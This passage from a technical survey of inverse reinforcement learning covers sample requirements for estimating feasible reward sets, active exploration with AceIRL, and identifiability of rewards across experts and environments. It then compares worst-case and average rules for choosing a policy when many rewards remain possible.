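Even with the best of these figures, the upper bound is about 60,000 times the lower one. "Matching up to logarithmic factors" describes how the requirement grows. For example, halving ε multiplies both bounds by about four. Someone with 10 million samples can't tell from this whether they have enough for a problem of this size.

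If the learner doesn't know the expert's policy, it needs comparatively few additional samples. When the expert plays one action per state and step, the learner can recover the whole policy with SH queries, or 240 here. When the expert mixes between actions and plays each of them at least 1% of the time, the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues is about 14,000 samples, and their algorithm needs at most about 660,000. These figures don't depend on ε, because missing a single action can put the estimated set at a distance of 1 from the true one.

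These samples reduce only estimation error. After 28 billion samples, the Hausdorff distance is at most 0.1, but the diameter of the true set is still 2. In the first hard problem, a learner that has found a\* knows exactly how the immediate rewards must compensate for that action's effect, but still doesn't know whether the expert prefers s₊ or s₋.

### The cost of covering every reward

The upper bound contains a second S because the Hausdorff distance allows for a worst-case V, which requires the learner to estimate the whole distribution over next states for each combination. In a reference-pair guarantee the true reward is fixed, so the learner only has to estimate one average per combination.

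Metelli and colleagues describe this as the difference between their proof and earlier ones, which could use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. In the example above, with V fixed and the number of samples chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.2 million samples per combination. The stronger guarantee, which covers every V, requires 2.9 million. That is about 2.5 times as many, rather than 20 times, because S is added to log(SAH/δ), which is already about 11 here. With 1,000 states and everything else the same, the ratio would be about 52.

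The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid needing this many samples in general, since in the second construction the learner must identify an entire pattern of tilts. The same effect appears in reward-free exploration, where a learner first explores an environment and must then be able to plan for any reward. In both problems the learner doesn't know which next states will matter. Assuming more structure can reduce the number of samples needed. For example, when transitions are linear in d known features, the confidence term in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) contains d instead of the number of states.

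Knowing how many extra samples a Hausdorff guarantee requires makes it easier to judge whether the guarantee is worth having. For a small problem, it needs only slightly more data than a guarantee for one reward. For a large problem, a user who will test only a few rewards, chosen in advance, could save most of the data by asking for accuracy on those rewards alone.

### Exploring without a generative model

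A generative model is realistic for a simulator but not for a robot that has to travel to a state before it can act there. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, instead runs episodes from a fixed starting state and records what the expert would do in each state it visits.

AceIRL first calculates how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and step, which depends on the number of visits. It then works backwards from the last step,

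E(s, a) = C(s, a) + average over next states of the largest E(s′, a′),

where C is the uncertainty at the current step and E is the total uncertainty from there on, capped at the largest possible return. This has the same form as an ordinary planning problem with uncertainty in place of reward. In the simple version of the algorithm, AceIRL Greedy, the agent follows the policy that collects the most uncertainty, updates its estimates, and stops when four times the total uncertainty at the start is at most ε.

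The full version makes two changes. It predicts how much each policy would reduce the uncertainty over the next batch of episodes, because a state that is very uncertain now may need only a few visits. It also ignores policies that are unlikely to be optimal, keeping only those whose value is close to the best under a reward from any IRL algorithm. It then finds the exploration policy by solving a convex optimisation problem before each batch.

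Lindner and colleagues state that AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards of at most 1, the same as their rate for uniform sampling with a generative model. The higher power of H comes from measuring errors in value, which can be H times as large as errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues' correction adds a factor of S, making the rate H⁵S²A/ε². Converting US-IRL's guarantee into value loss gives the same rate for large S.

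The experiments measured how many samples each method needed to find a policy with normalised regret below 0.4, where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The figures below are averages over 50 runs. The first two environments use batches of 50 episodes and the other three use single episodes. TRAVEL is the active sampling method from the 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, adapted to this task.

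| Environment | Uniform, generative model | TRAVEL, generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain. In the other environments the differences were small. The results also depended on the batch size. With batches of 200 episodes, AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, only slightly fewer than random exploration, while AceIRL Greedy needed 52,000.

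The results support planning ahead over simply seeking out uncertainty, at least in environments where the agent must commit to one of several long paths. In Four Paths and Double Chain, AceIRL needed almost six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a generative model, although both have the same worst-case rate. The experiments evaluate the policy from a single recovered reward, so they do not test the guarantee for the feasible set. Their target, a regret of 0.4, is also lenient.

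### Rates that depend on the problem

Worst-case rates are pessimistic for easy problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, difficulty is often measured by the gap, which is how much worse the second-best action is than the best one. For problems that are linear in d features, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that any algorithm loses at least on the order of dH³ log(K)/Δ in return over K episodes, where Δ is the smallest gap. This bound shrinks as Δ grows, so problems with large gaps can be much easier.

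Such a gap is hard to define for the feasible set because each reward in the set has its own. The zero reward has no gap. If the expert takes one action per state, a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others has a gap of 2 in every environment. Therefore, neither the smallest nor the largest gap in the set distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one.

Lindner and colleagues avoid this by using the gap of one particular reward, the true reward closest to the one their IRL algorithm selected. Their second rate for AceIRL is of order

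H⁴SA × (ε′/ε)² / Δ²,

where ε′ is now the accuracy reached one batch before the algorithm stopped. If batches are small, ε′/ε stays roughly constant, and the number of samples hardly grows as ε shrinks. (As printed, Δ is the smallest advantage over all actions, including the expert's own, which is always zero. The rate makes sense only if Δ leaves those actions out.) The rate also depends on the selection rule, so it does not describe the difficulty of estimating the whole set.

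In 2023, Metelli and colleagues listed a problem-dependent rate as an open question for IRL and for every other setting without a given reward. Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no such rate for the Hausdorff requirement. The rate could plausibly depend on the number of next states that each action can reach. If that number is at most 5, as in many grids, one can replace S log 2 with 5 log 2 in the bound on the transition error, which reduces the 2.8 billion samples in the example to about 1.7 billion. This helps more when S is large, but it does not identify which rewards are hard to determine.

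Recent work has made more progress by changing what the learner has to estimate. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) requires only a policy that is close to optimal with high probability. The learner knows the transition probabilities and has a prior over rewards, and the expert makes random mistakes, with worse mistakes less likely. The learner chooses the starting state of each demonstration to gain as much information as possible about where its own policy may be going wrong. Once it knows which of two actions is better in a state, it doesn't need to learn by how much, whereas an estimate of the feasible set has to be accurate about every possible size of that difference.

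Bajgar and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations. They also show that an earlier heuristic, which selects states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, can fail because all actions may be equally good in those states. In a grid with a "jail" that the agent can't leave, the heuristic can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever without gaining any information.

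Villin and colleagues do obtain a problem-dependent quantity, for experts who follow the maximum-entropy model and rewards that are linear in known features. They use the curvature of the optimal value function, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a small change in the reward. A few demonstrations are enough when the curvature is large, but no number of demonstrations in that environment helps when it is zero, as it is for shaping.

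Their learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Their bound on the length of this warm-up is inversely proportional to the curvature in the least informative direction that the environments can reveal. After the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations where they add the most information, and the loss from using the recovered reward in any of the environments falls roughly as 1/n over n rounds. This is faster than the usual 1/√n because, close to the true reward, the loss is proportional to the square of the error in the reward.

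The bound on the warm-up is conservative and depends on the expert's unknown reward. In the experiments, a much shorter warm-up was enough, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. These demonstrations come from several environments, so they can also narrow the set of rewards that fit, which more samples from one environment can't do.

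## How much ambiguity remains after perfect estimation

With enough samples, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated feasible set and the true one goes to zero. The learner then knows exactly which rewards fit the expert, but still doesn't know which of them is the expert's. The diameter of the feasible set measures this remaining ambiguity. It is the largest distance between two members of the set,

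diam(R) = sup over r and r′ in R of d(r, r′).

If the inner distance d is a pseudometric and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most ε, their diameters differ by at most 2ε. Take two true rewards that are as far apart as possible. Each has an estimated reward within ε of it, so by the triangle inequality those two estimated rewards are at most 2ε closer together than the true ones. The same argument works with the sets swapped. A learner with a good estimate of the set can therefore also report how ambiguous the demonstration is.

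The diameter is informative only if the inner distance ignores shaping and scale, because with the entrywise difference the diameter is 2 for every expert. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance that ranges from 0 to 1. In the three-action example, the STARC distance equals the EPIC-style distance from the earlier sections.

### Worst-case and best-case ambiguity

Some experts' behaviour reveals more about their reward function than others'. Skalse and Abate measure the worst-case ambiguity with the upper diameter, which is the largest diameter that any behaviour of the assumed kind of expert could leave. They measure the best-case ambiguity with the lower diameter, which is the smallest.

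In the three-action example, if the expert plays only a₁, the possible rewards form the 120-degree arc, which has a diameter of 0.87. If the expert is indifferent between a₁ and a₂ and plays both, the only possible reward direction is (1, 1, −2), so the diameter is 0. The upper diameter is therefore 0.87 and the lower diameter is 0.

These figures exclude constant rewards because the zero reward is at distance 0.5 from every direction. Skalse and Abate rule out the zero reward here by assuming that the expert plays every optimal action.

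They prove that the same pattern holds for optimal experts in general. The lower diameter is 0 and the upper diameter is positive in every environment, except one with a single state and two actions. They don't calculate the upper diameter, but expect it to be quite large in most environments. This is supported by a larger version of the example, with 11 actions, where the expert plays only the first. One reward might penalise five of the other actions by 1, and another might penalise the remaining five by 1. Both rewards fit the expert, and they are 0.96 apart.

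The lower diameter of 0 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it requires ties. Skalse and Abate describe such cases as marginal.

The diameter also doesn't show which questions about the reward remain unanswered. The directions from (1, 1, −2) to (2, −1, −1) form an arc with a diameter of 0.5, and so do the directions from (1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). Every reward in the first arc ranks a₁ at least as high as the other actions, but in the second arc either a₁ or a₂ may be best.

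Someone who has to pick one reward may care more about the radius, which is the largest error that remains after choosing the best single reward to represent the set. For the 120-degree arc, the best choice is the reward in the middle, and the radius is 0.5, its distance from either end. If the inner distance is a pseudometric, the radius is at least half the diameter. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that this bound can fail for the value loss, which violates the triangle inequality. In its example, the diameter is H, the largest possible loss over H steps, but the radius is zero. The diameter is H because the set includes a reward under which every policy is optimal, so an agent trained on it may incur the maximum loss. The radius is zero because a learner can instead return a reward under which only the expert's policy is optimal.

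### Asking the expert to choose again

Suppose that a₁ becomes unavailable and the expert plays a₂. The learner can then infer that r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃. This leaves the 60-degree arc from (1, 1, −2) to (2, −1, −1), and the diameter falls from 0.87 to 0.5.

Further choices among the same three actions don't help, because their complete ranking is already known. The strength of the expert's preferences remains ambiguous. Action a₂ could be almost as good as a₁ or almost as bad as a₃, and an optimal expert would make the same choices in either case.

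The learner can find out more if the expert also chooses between gambles. If the expert prefers a₂ to a coin toss between a₁ and a₃, then r₂ is at least halfway from r₃ to r₁. This cuts the arc to 30 degrees and the diameter to 0.26. The next gamble can use odds that halve the range of possible positions for r₂ again. After ten such gambles, the learner knows the position of r₂ to within about a thousandth of the gap between r₃ and r₁.

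Each gamble amounts to a new environment with different transition probabilities. According to Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh showed that a learner that selects the environments in which it observes optimal experts can recover the reward to within a constant shift. The learner has to fix the scale separately, because optimal choices don't reveal it.

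### Experts whose mistakes are informative

A noisily rational expert reveals how strong its preferences are even without gambles. One common model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who plays each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the optimal Q-value and β determines how strongly the expert favours better actions. With a single step, this expert behaves exactly like the maximum-entropy expert. In the three-action example with β equal to 1, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again imply that r₁ exceeds r₂ by 1.25 and r₃ by 1.95. Only one direction fits, so the diameter is 0. A wrong value of β would change only the scale of the inferred reward.

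When a task takes several steps, the Boltzmann-rational expert values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards, whereas the maximum-entropy expert allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train routes, one direct and one slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly prefer the direct route, and the maximum-entropy model roughly captures this preference.

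Skalse and Abate prove that either kind of behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution if the learner assumes the right model. Neither change affects how a reward ranks policies in the demonstration environment, so the upper and lower diameters are both 0 under any STARC distance for that environment.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward remains undetermined when the expert follows a maximum-entropy policy. With S states and A actions, the reward has S × A entries. The policy gives only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so S numbers remain free, one value for each state. With 20 states and 4 actions, the policy fixes 60 of the reward's 80 dimensions. An optimal expert who takes one action per state fixes none of them and only imposes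 inequalities on the reward.

### Two environments or two discount factors

The S free values don't affect behaviour in the environment where the expert gave the demonstration, but they may affect it in other environments. A value function V contributes V(s) − γE[V(s′)] to the reward, and the average E depends on the transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the contribution may no longer cancel out. A reward learned in one environment can therefore fail in another, but for the same reason a demonstration in the second environment provides new information.

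Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it observes maximum-entropy experts with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. Two discount factors in one environment can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Recovery fails if non-constant potentials, one in each environment, can change the reward in the same way, and the condition rules this out.

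For example, suppose there are two states, x and y, and an agent can stay or switch. One expert has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. For the first expert, a value function v contributes v(s) − 0.9v(s), or 0.1v(s), to the reward for staying. For the second, a value function w contributes 0.5w(s). The contributions agree only if w = 0.2v. For switching from x to y, they are

v(x) − 0.9v(y) and 0.2v(x) − 0.1v(y),

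which are equal only if v(x) = v(y). Only constant functions pass both tests, so the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant. The less patient expert cares less about where an action leads. Comparing the two therefore separates the immediate reward from the value of the next state.

Rolland and colleagues object that Cao and colleagues didn't verify their condition in their own experiments, and that it is difficult to verify as stated. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent test, which uses a matrix with one row for each state and action and 2S columns, one for each state's value in each of the two environments. The entries in a row give the contributions of these values to the reward for that state and action. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2S − 1, meaning that 2S − 1 of its columns are linearly independent.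 With three environments, the matrix needs rank 3S − 1.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of d known features makes it easier to recover, especially if d is small. Rolland and colleagues derive a similar rank test for this case.

The test is exact when the learner knows the transition probabilities, but even small errors in them can change the matrix's rank. As with state-only rewards, random variation can make two actions with identical effects look different, so the estimated matrix may pass the test although the true one fails. In fact, the test for two discount factors in one environment is equivalent to the test for recovering a state-only reward from one expert. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated transition probabilities.

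Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that depends only on its own previous value. For example, a farmer may enjoy sunny days but can't bring them about, so none of the farmer's choices will reveal this preference. This result seems less serious than it sounds, because the missing preference can't change the best policy in any environment where the weather stays outside the agent's control. Rolland et al. therefore give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment even though the learner can't recover the reward itself.

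### Using the reward in a changed environment

A demonstration from only one environment gives no guarantee for transfer. The table shows the lower and upper diameters that Skalse and Abate derive. For the changed environment, they use their standard STARC distance, whose maximum is 1.

| Assumed expert | Same environment, lower | Same environment, upper | Changed environment, lower | Changed environment, upper |
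|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0 | Above 0, with one exception | 1 | 1 |

Even an arbitrarily small change in a single state is enough. Because the lower diameter is also 1, the expert's behaviour never resolves the ambiguity.

To see why, let x be a reward that affects behaviour in the new environment but not in the old one, such as the opposite rewards for heads and tails in the coin example. If r fits the expert, then so do r + kx and r − kx, for any number k. As k grows, these two rewards point in nearly opposite directions in the new environment, so the distance between them approaches 1.

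Changing the discount factor has the same effect if the agent's actions can influence the next state. Under a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is harmless shaping. Under a discount factor of 0.91, the same addition equals harmless shaping plus an extra term of −0.01Φ(s′), which is −100 if the next state has a potential of 10,000.

These results depend on very large rewards that cancel. For a noisily rational expert with a known β, limiting the size of rewards would help a lot. If no entry exceeds 10 in size, a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time can expose a hidden difference of at most 0.1, which is small next to the 1.25 and 1.95 in the example. The limit doesn't help with an optimal expert, because the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, so one can make r smaller instead of making kx larger and keep the sum within the limit.

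### When the model of the expert is wrong

A diameter of zero means only that there is no distance between any two rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the learner has the wrong model of the expert, all of those rewards may be wrong.

Suppose the true reward is (10, 9, 0). The expert plays a₁ 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two actions at random. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality sees probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and concludes that a₂ and a₃ are equally good. The diameter is 0, but the inferred reward is 0.46 away from the true one.

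The learner still identified the best action. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes Boltzmann-rationality recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the real expert plays every action with positive probability and plays the optimal ones most often. To recover the right ranking of all policies, the expert must be Boltzmann-rational, although the learner may have the wrong β. Similarly, a learner who assumes the maximum-entropy model may have the wrong weight on randomness, but the rest of the model must be correct. A learner who assumes an optimal expert must be exactly right about how the expert behaves.

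If the expert's policy is always close to what the model predicts, the inferred reward is reliably close to the true one only when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model of the expert meets this condition under the paper's distance. For example, the rewards (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are opposites, at the maximum distance of 1. But with β equal to 1, the probability of each action differs by less than half a percentage point between experts with these rewards.

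This is a serious problem for experts who are nearly indifferent, but small errors in the recorded probabilities don't always change the inferred reward much. If a learner records probabilities of 0.69, 0.2 and 0.11 instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the inferred reward moves by only about 0.02. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but the errors shrink as the models improve.

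Mistakes about the discount factor are more worrying, because even a mild one can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Most IRL methods assume that people discount exponentially, with the same factor for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, in which the factor changes with the length of the delay, describes people better.

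### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

Weaker experts can also provide information if the learner knows roughly how good they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* assumes that one expert is optimal and that each of the others loses at most a known amount ξ in value from any state. The explicit form of the feasible set still applies, but the expected sum of discounted penalties that a weaker expert incurs from any starting state must now be at most ξ.

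This limits the penalty for an action to ξ divided by the product of the weaker expert's expected discounted number of visits to the state and the probability that it plays the action there. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty could otherwise be as large as 10. If a weaker expert with ξ = 0.5 makes 5 expected discounted visits to the state and always plays the action there, the penalty is at most 0.1.

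A weaker expert is therefore most informative when it behaves differently from the optimal expert but performs almost as well. It adds nothing if it copies the optimal expert, or if its ξ is 10 or more, because the limit then excludes no rewards.

The paper's conclusion that weaker experts can significantly shrink the feasible set holds for the range of possible penalties, but not for the diameter. In the three-action example, suppose a second expert plays a₂ and loses at most 0.1. Dividing any reward that fits the optimal expert by a large enough number makes it fit the second expert too. Division doesn't change a reward's direction, so all the directions in the 120-degree arc remain, and the diameter is still 0.87. The entrywise diameter doesn't change either, because constant rewards still fit.

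The second expert becomes very useful once the learner knows the scale. If the best action beats the worst by exactly 1, then a₂ has a penalty of at most 0.1 and a₃ must have a penalty of 1, so the diameter falls to about 0.05.

Estimating this smaller set requires at least as many samples as estimating the set for one optimal expert. With discounting, that requirement is of order

SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ((1 − γ)²ε²).

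Weaker experts who sometimes act at random can add a second requirement, of order

q² S log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²).

Here π_min is the smallest probability with which a weaker expert plays any of its actions, and q is the largest ξ divided by π_min. The printed definition of π_min takes a maximum over actions, but the paper's description requires a minimum. Uniform sampling matches the larger of the two requirements up to logarithmic factors if q is below 1.

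The second requirement is usually minor. With 20 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, ξ = 0.05 and π_min = 0.1, the first formula gives about 20 million samples and the second about 23,000, ignoring constants. Raising ξ to 0.5 makes q equal to 5 and increases the guarantee for uniform sampling 25-fold, to about 490 million. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm or a better analysis could avoid this increase. Each sample also includes an action from every expert, so the number of demonstrated actions grows with the number of experts.

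### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

If no expert is optimal, a single demonstration leaves even more ambiguity. For an imperfect expert, Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set as the rewards under which the expert's loss is between L and U. If L is zero, this set contains every reward under which the expert is optimal, and usually many others. A positive L excludes the zero reward but may still leave opposite rewards in the set. For example, an expert who plays a₂ loses 1 under both (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are at the maximum distance from each other.

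*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* combines several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared limit on its loss, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, and the loss is a discounted average per step.

Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set. The new demonstrator removes at least one if and only if its loss would exceed its declared limit under some reward still in the set. A simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary, uses the time it spends on state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators never visited. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its discounted time on others, a declared limit below 0.3/100 = 0.003 guarantees that the set shrinks.

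The paper measures how well the set identifies the true optimal policy by a gap, the largest loss of that policy under any reward in the set. The earlier error bound implies that the spurious side of the Hausdorff distance to the optimal expert's feasible set goes to zero as the gap does. If the gap is zero, the true optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward. Those rewards may still differ in every other way, as the rewards that fit an optimal expert do.

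The paper proves two upper bounds on the gap. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. This bound is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of time that the mixture and the optimal policy spend on each state-action pair, plus the mixture's average declared limit. In the three-action example, suppose a demonstrator plays a₁ 90% of the time and a₂ 10% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.1. The differences add up to 0.2, so the gap is at most 0.3. The actual gap is about 0.11.

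The other theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. A reward is wrong here if the true optimal policy loses more than δ under it. The theorem compares each wrong reward with a reference reward under which the true optimal policy is optimal. It requires that some demonstrator lose at least its limit minus δ under the reference reward, and that the optimal policy's lead over this demonstrator be larger under the wrong reward. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator then trails the optimal policy by more than its limit minus δ, and the optimal policy trails the best policy for that reward by more than δ. The demonstrator's total loss therefore exceeds its limit, so the learner rejects the wrong reward. If these conditions hold for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ.

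However, the gap can't reach zero if every declared limit is positive. Demonstrators lose nothing under a constant reward and very little under a nearly constant one, so nearly constant rewards satisfy every limit. Some of these rewards slightly favour the wrong policy. In the three-action example they point in every direction, so the diameter is 1. They count for little in the gap because the losses are small, but an agent trained on one of them could still learn the wrong behaviour. The paper therefore selects the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy that the user knows or assumes to be much worse.

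Its main experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. The demonstrators know only some of the portals and take the best route they can without the others. The table gives the loss of the true optimal policy under the selected reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
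| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The rows in which each demonstrator knows a different portal are the most informative, because none of these demonstrators is close to optimal. The feasible-set method combines what they know, while the maximum-entropy method fits their average behaviour, which ignores most of the portals.

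In a second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. With the feasible-set method, the trained model preferred a correct response to a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. With the maximum-entropy method, it averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

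Both experiments evaluate a single selected reward, so they don't measure how much ambiguity remains in the set. The feasible-set method also benefits from the baseline policy and the declared limits. A user may not know these limits, and the paper suggests starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance. If a limit becomes too tight, the learner may exclude the true reward.

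## Choosing a policy when many rewards remain possible

Rewards that fit the same demonstration can make different behaviour optimal in a new environment, so even an agent that knows the feasible set exactly needs a rule for choosing what to do. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this choice for an agent that can't get more demonstrations. The new environment may differ from the demonstrator's in its transition probabilities or discount factor, or may limit some quantity, such as fuel use.

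Let J(π; r) be the expected return of policy π in the new environment under reward r. If r is the true reward, π loses

L(π, r) = max over π′ of J(π′; r) − J(π; r),

where π′ ranges over the policies that respect the limit. The agent would like to minimise this loss under the expert's reward, but knows only that the expert's reward is in the feasible set R.

### Three rules

Most IRL algorithms pick one reward r̃ from the set and plan on it:

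choose π to minimise L(π, r̃).

This takes little computation, and it works perfectly if r̃ is the expert's reward. Lazzati and Metelli therefore call such methods "best-case", and write them as minimising the loss over both the policy and the reward. Taken literally, that formula allows any policy when the expert is optimal, because the set contains the zero reward. The result depends entirely on how the algorithm picks r̃. Maximum-margin methods use a heuristic that makes sense for imitating the expert but has little justification elsewhere.

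The worst-case rule guards against every feasible reward at once:

choose π to minimise the maximum of L(π, r) over all r in R ∩ B,

where B is a bounded set of rewards. Its advantage is a guarantee. Whichever of these rewards is the expert's, the agent loses no more than the calculated maximum.

The average rule gives each reward a weight w(r):

choose π to minimise ∫ w(r) L(π, r) dr over R.

If the weights match how likely each reward is, no other policy has a lower expected loss. The first term of L doesn't depend on π, and J is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the return under the average reward. The agent can therefore compute the average reward and then solve an ordinary planning problem.

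### Removing the expert's action

Suppose a₁ becomes unavailable in the three-action example, and let p be the probability that the agent plays a₂ rather than a₃. The demonstration shows only that neither action is better than a₁.

A heuristic may pick either a₂ or a₃ without evidence for that choice. The rewards (1, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 1) are both consistent with the expert's behaviour, but a₂ is better than a₃ under the first and worse under the second. The two actions tie under the maximum-margin reward, so the choice depends on how the planning software breaks ties.

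The worst-case rule gives no answer if rewards can be of any size. Under (k, k, 0) the agent loses k(1 − p), and under (k, 0, k) it loses kp. Both rewards fit the demonstrations for every positive k, and at least one of these losses grows without limit as k does. Every policy therefore has an infinite worst-case loss, so all policies tie under the rule. Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example for a discounted process.

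If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the worst cases are (1, 1, −1), with a loss of 2(1 − p), and (1, −1, 1), with a loss of 2p. The larger of these losses is smallest when p is 1/2, so the agent tosses a fair coin and loses at most 1.

Under the average rule, every p gives the same return, because the average reward is (0.5, −0.25, −0.25) when every reward in the bounded set has equal weight. Always playing a₂ and tossing a coin both lose 0.25 on average, but always playing a₂ can lose 2, while tossing a coin can lose at most 1. Using the worst-case loss as a tie-breaker would therefore halve the largest possible loss without changing the average loss.

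### The case for guarding against the worst

Lazzati and Metelli proposed the worst-case rule in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (January 2025). The paper bounds rewards between 0 and 1 from the start, so losses can't be infinite. They note that the rule can be too conservative and that it is unclear how the choice of bounds affects the answer. Finding the worst reward is also computationally hard in general, because it means maximising a convex function.

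The main argument for choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is that the learner knows only that the true reward is in the set. Averaging the loss over the set would require weights, which the demonstration doesn't provide. The user can also use the worst-case loss to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the task. If the loss is large even for the chosen policy, no policy can guarantee a good result, and the user should collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

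The paper's experiment applies this to predicting a preference. Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the learner estimates how much more she gets from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which way of driving Alice prefers, and a prediction from a single reward would have hidden that uncertainty.

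A conservative choice can also be a sensible compromise. Suppose the only feasible rewards are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Planning for either one risks losing 1 if the other is correct, whereas a₃ loses 0.5 under both, although it is best under neither. If the agent instead plans for the average reward with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), it plays a₁ and loses 1 if the second reward is correct.

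When one action is nearly safe, the worst-case rule barely hedges. If the feasible rewards are (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0), it plays a₁ about 91% of the time and a₂ otherwise, and loses at most 0.09. (The paper recommends an even mix, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

The objection about conservatism is more convincing for large sets. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that no policy does well in the worst case if the set contains enough different reward functions. In its example, one function rewards being in the first of two states and another rewards being in the second. The policy with the best worst case alternates between the states and gets half of the attainable value under either function.

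Some worst-case methods maximise the lowest return instead of minimising the largest loss. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) does this over all rewards consistent with an expert. In its route-planning example, the method chooses a road with a worst-case return of 90 over one with 70. But in the three-action example with a₁ removed, the reward (1, −1, −1) gives every policy a return of −1, so maximising the lowest return does not favour tossing a coin.

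*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) compares the two versions in a grid where demonstrations cover only some of the cells. The policy that maximises worst-case return takes a shortcut through red cells, while the one that minimises worst-case loss relative to the demonstrator avoids them. The method's parameter λ sets the balance between the worst case and the average. At λ = 1, the method plans with the average reward, and the resulting policy again takes the shortcut.

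The computational objection is serious, but approximations can help. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) replaces the set of rewards with a larger one that is easier to handle. On ten random problems with five actions and five possible rewards each, its method achieved 0.91 of the best possible worst-case return, compared with 0.60 for choosing actions uniformly at random. A feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so this result may not apply to one.

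### The average reward in closed form

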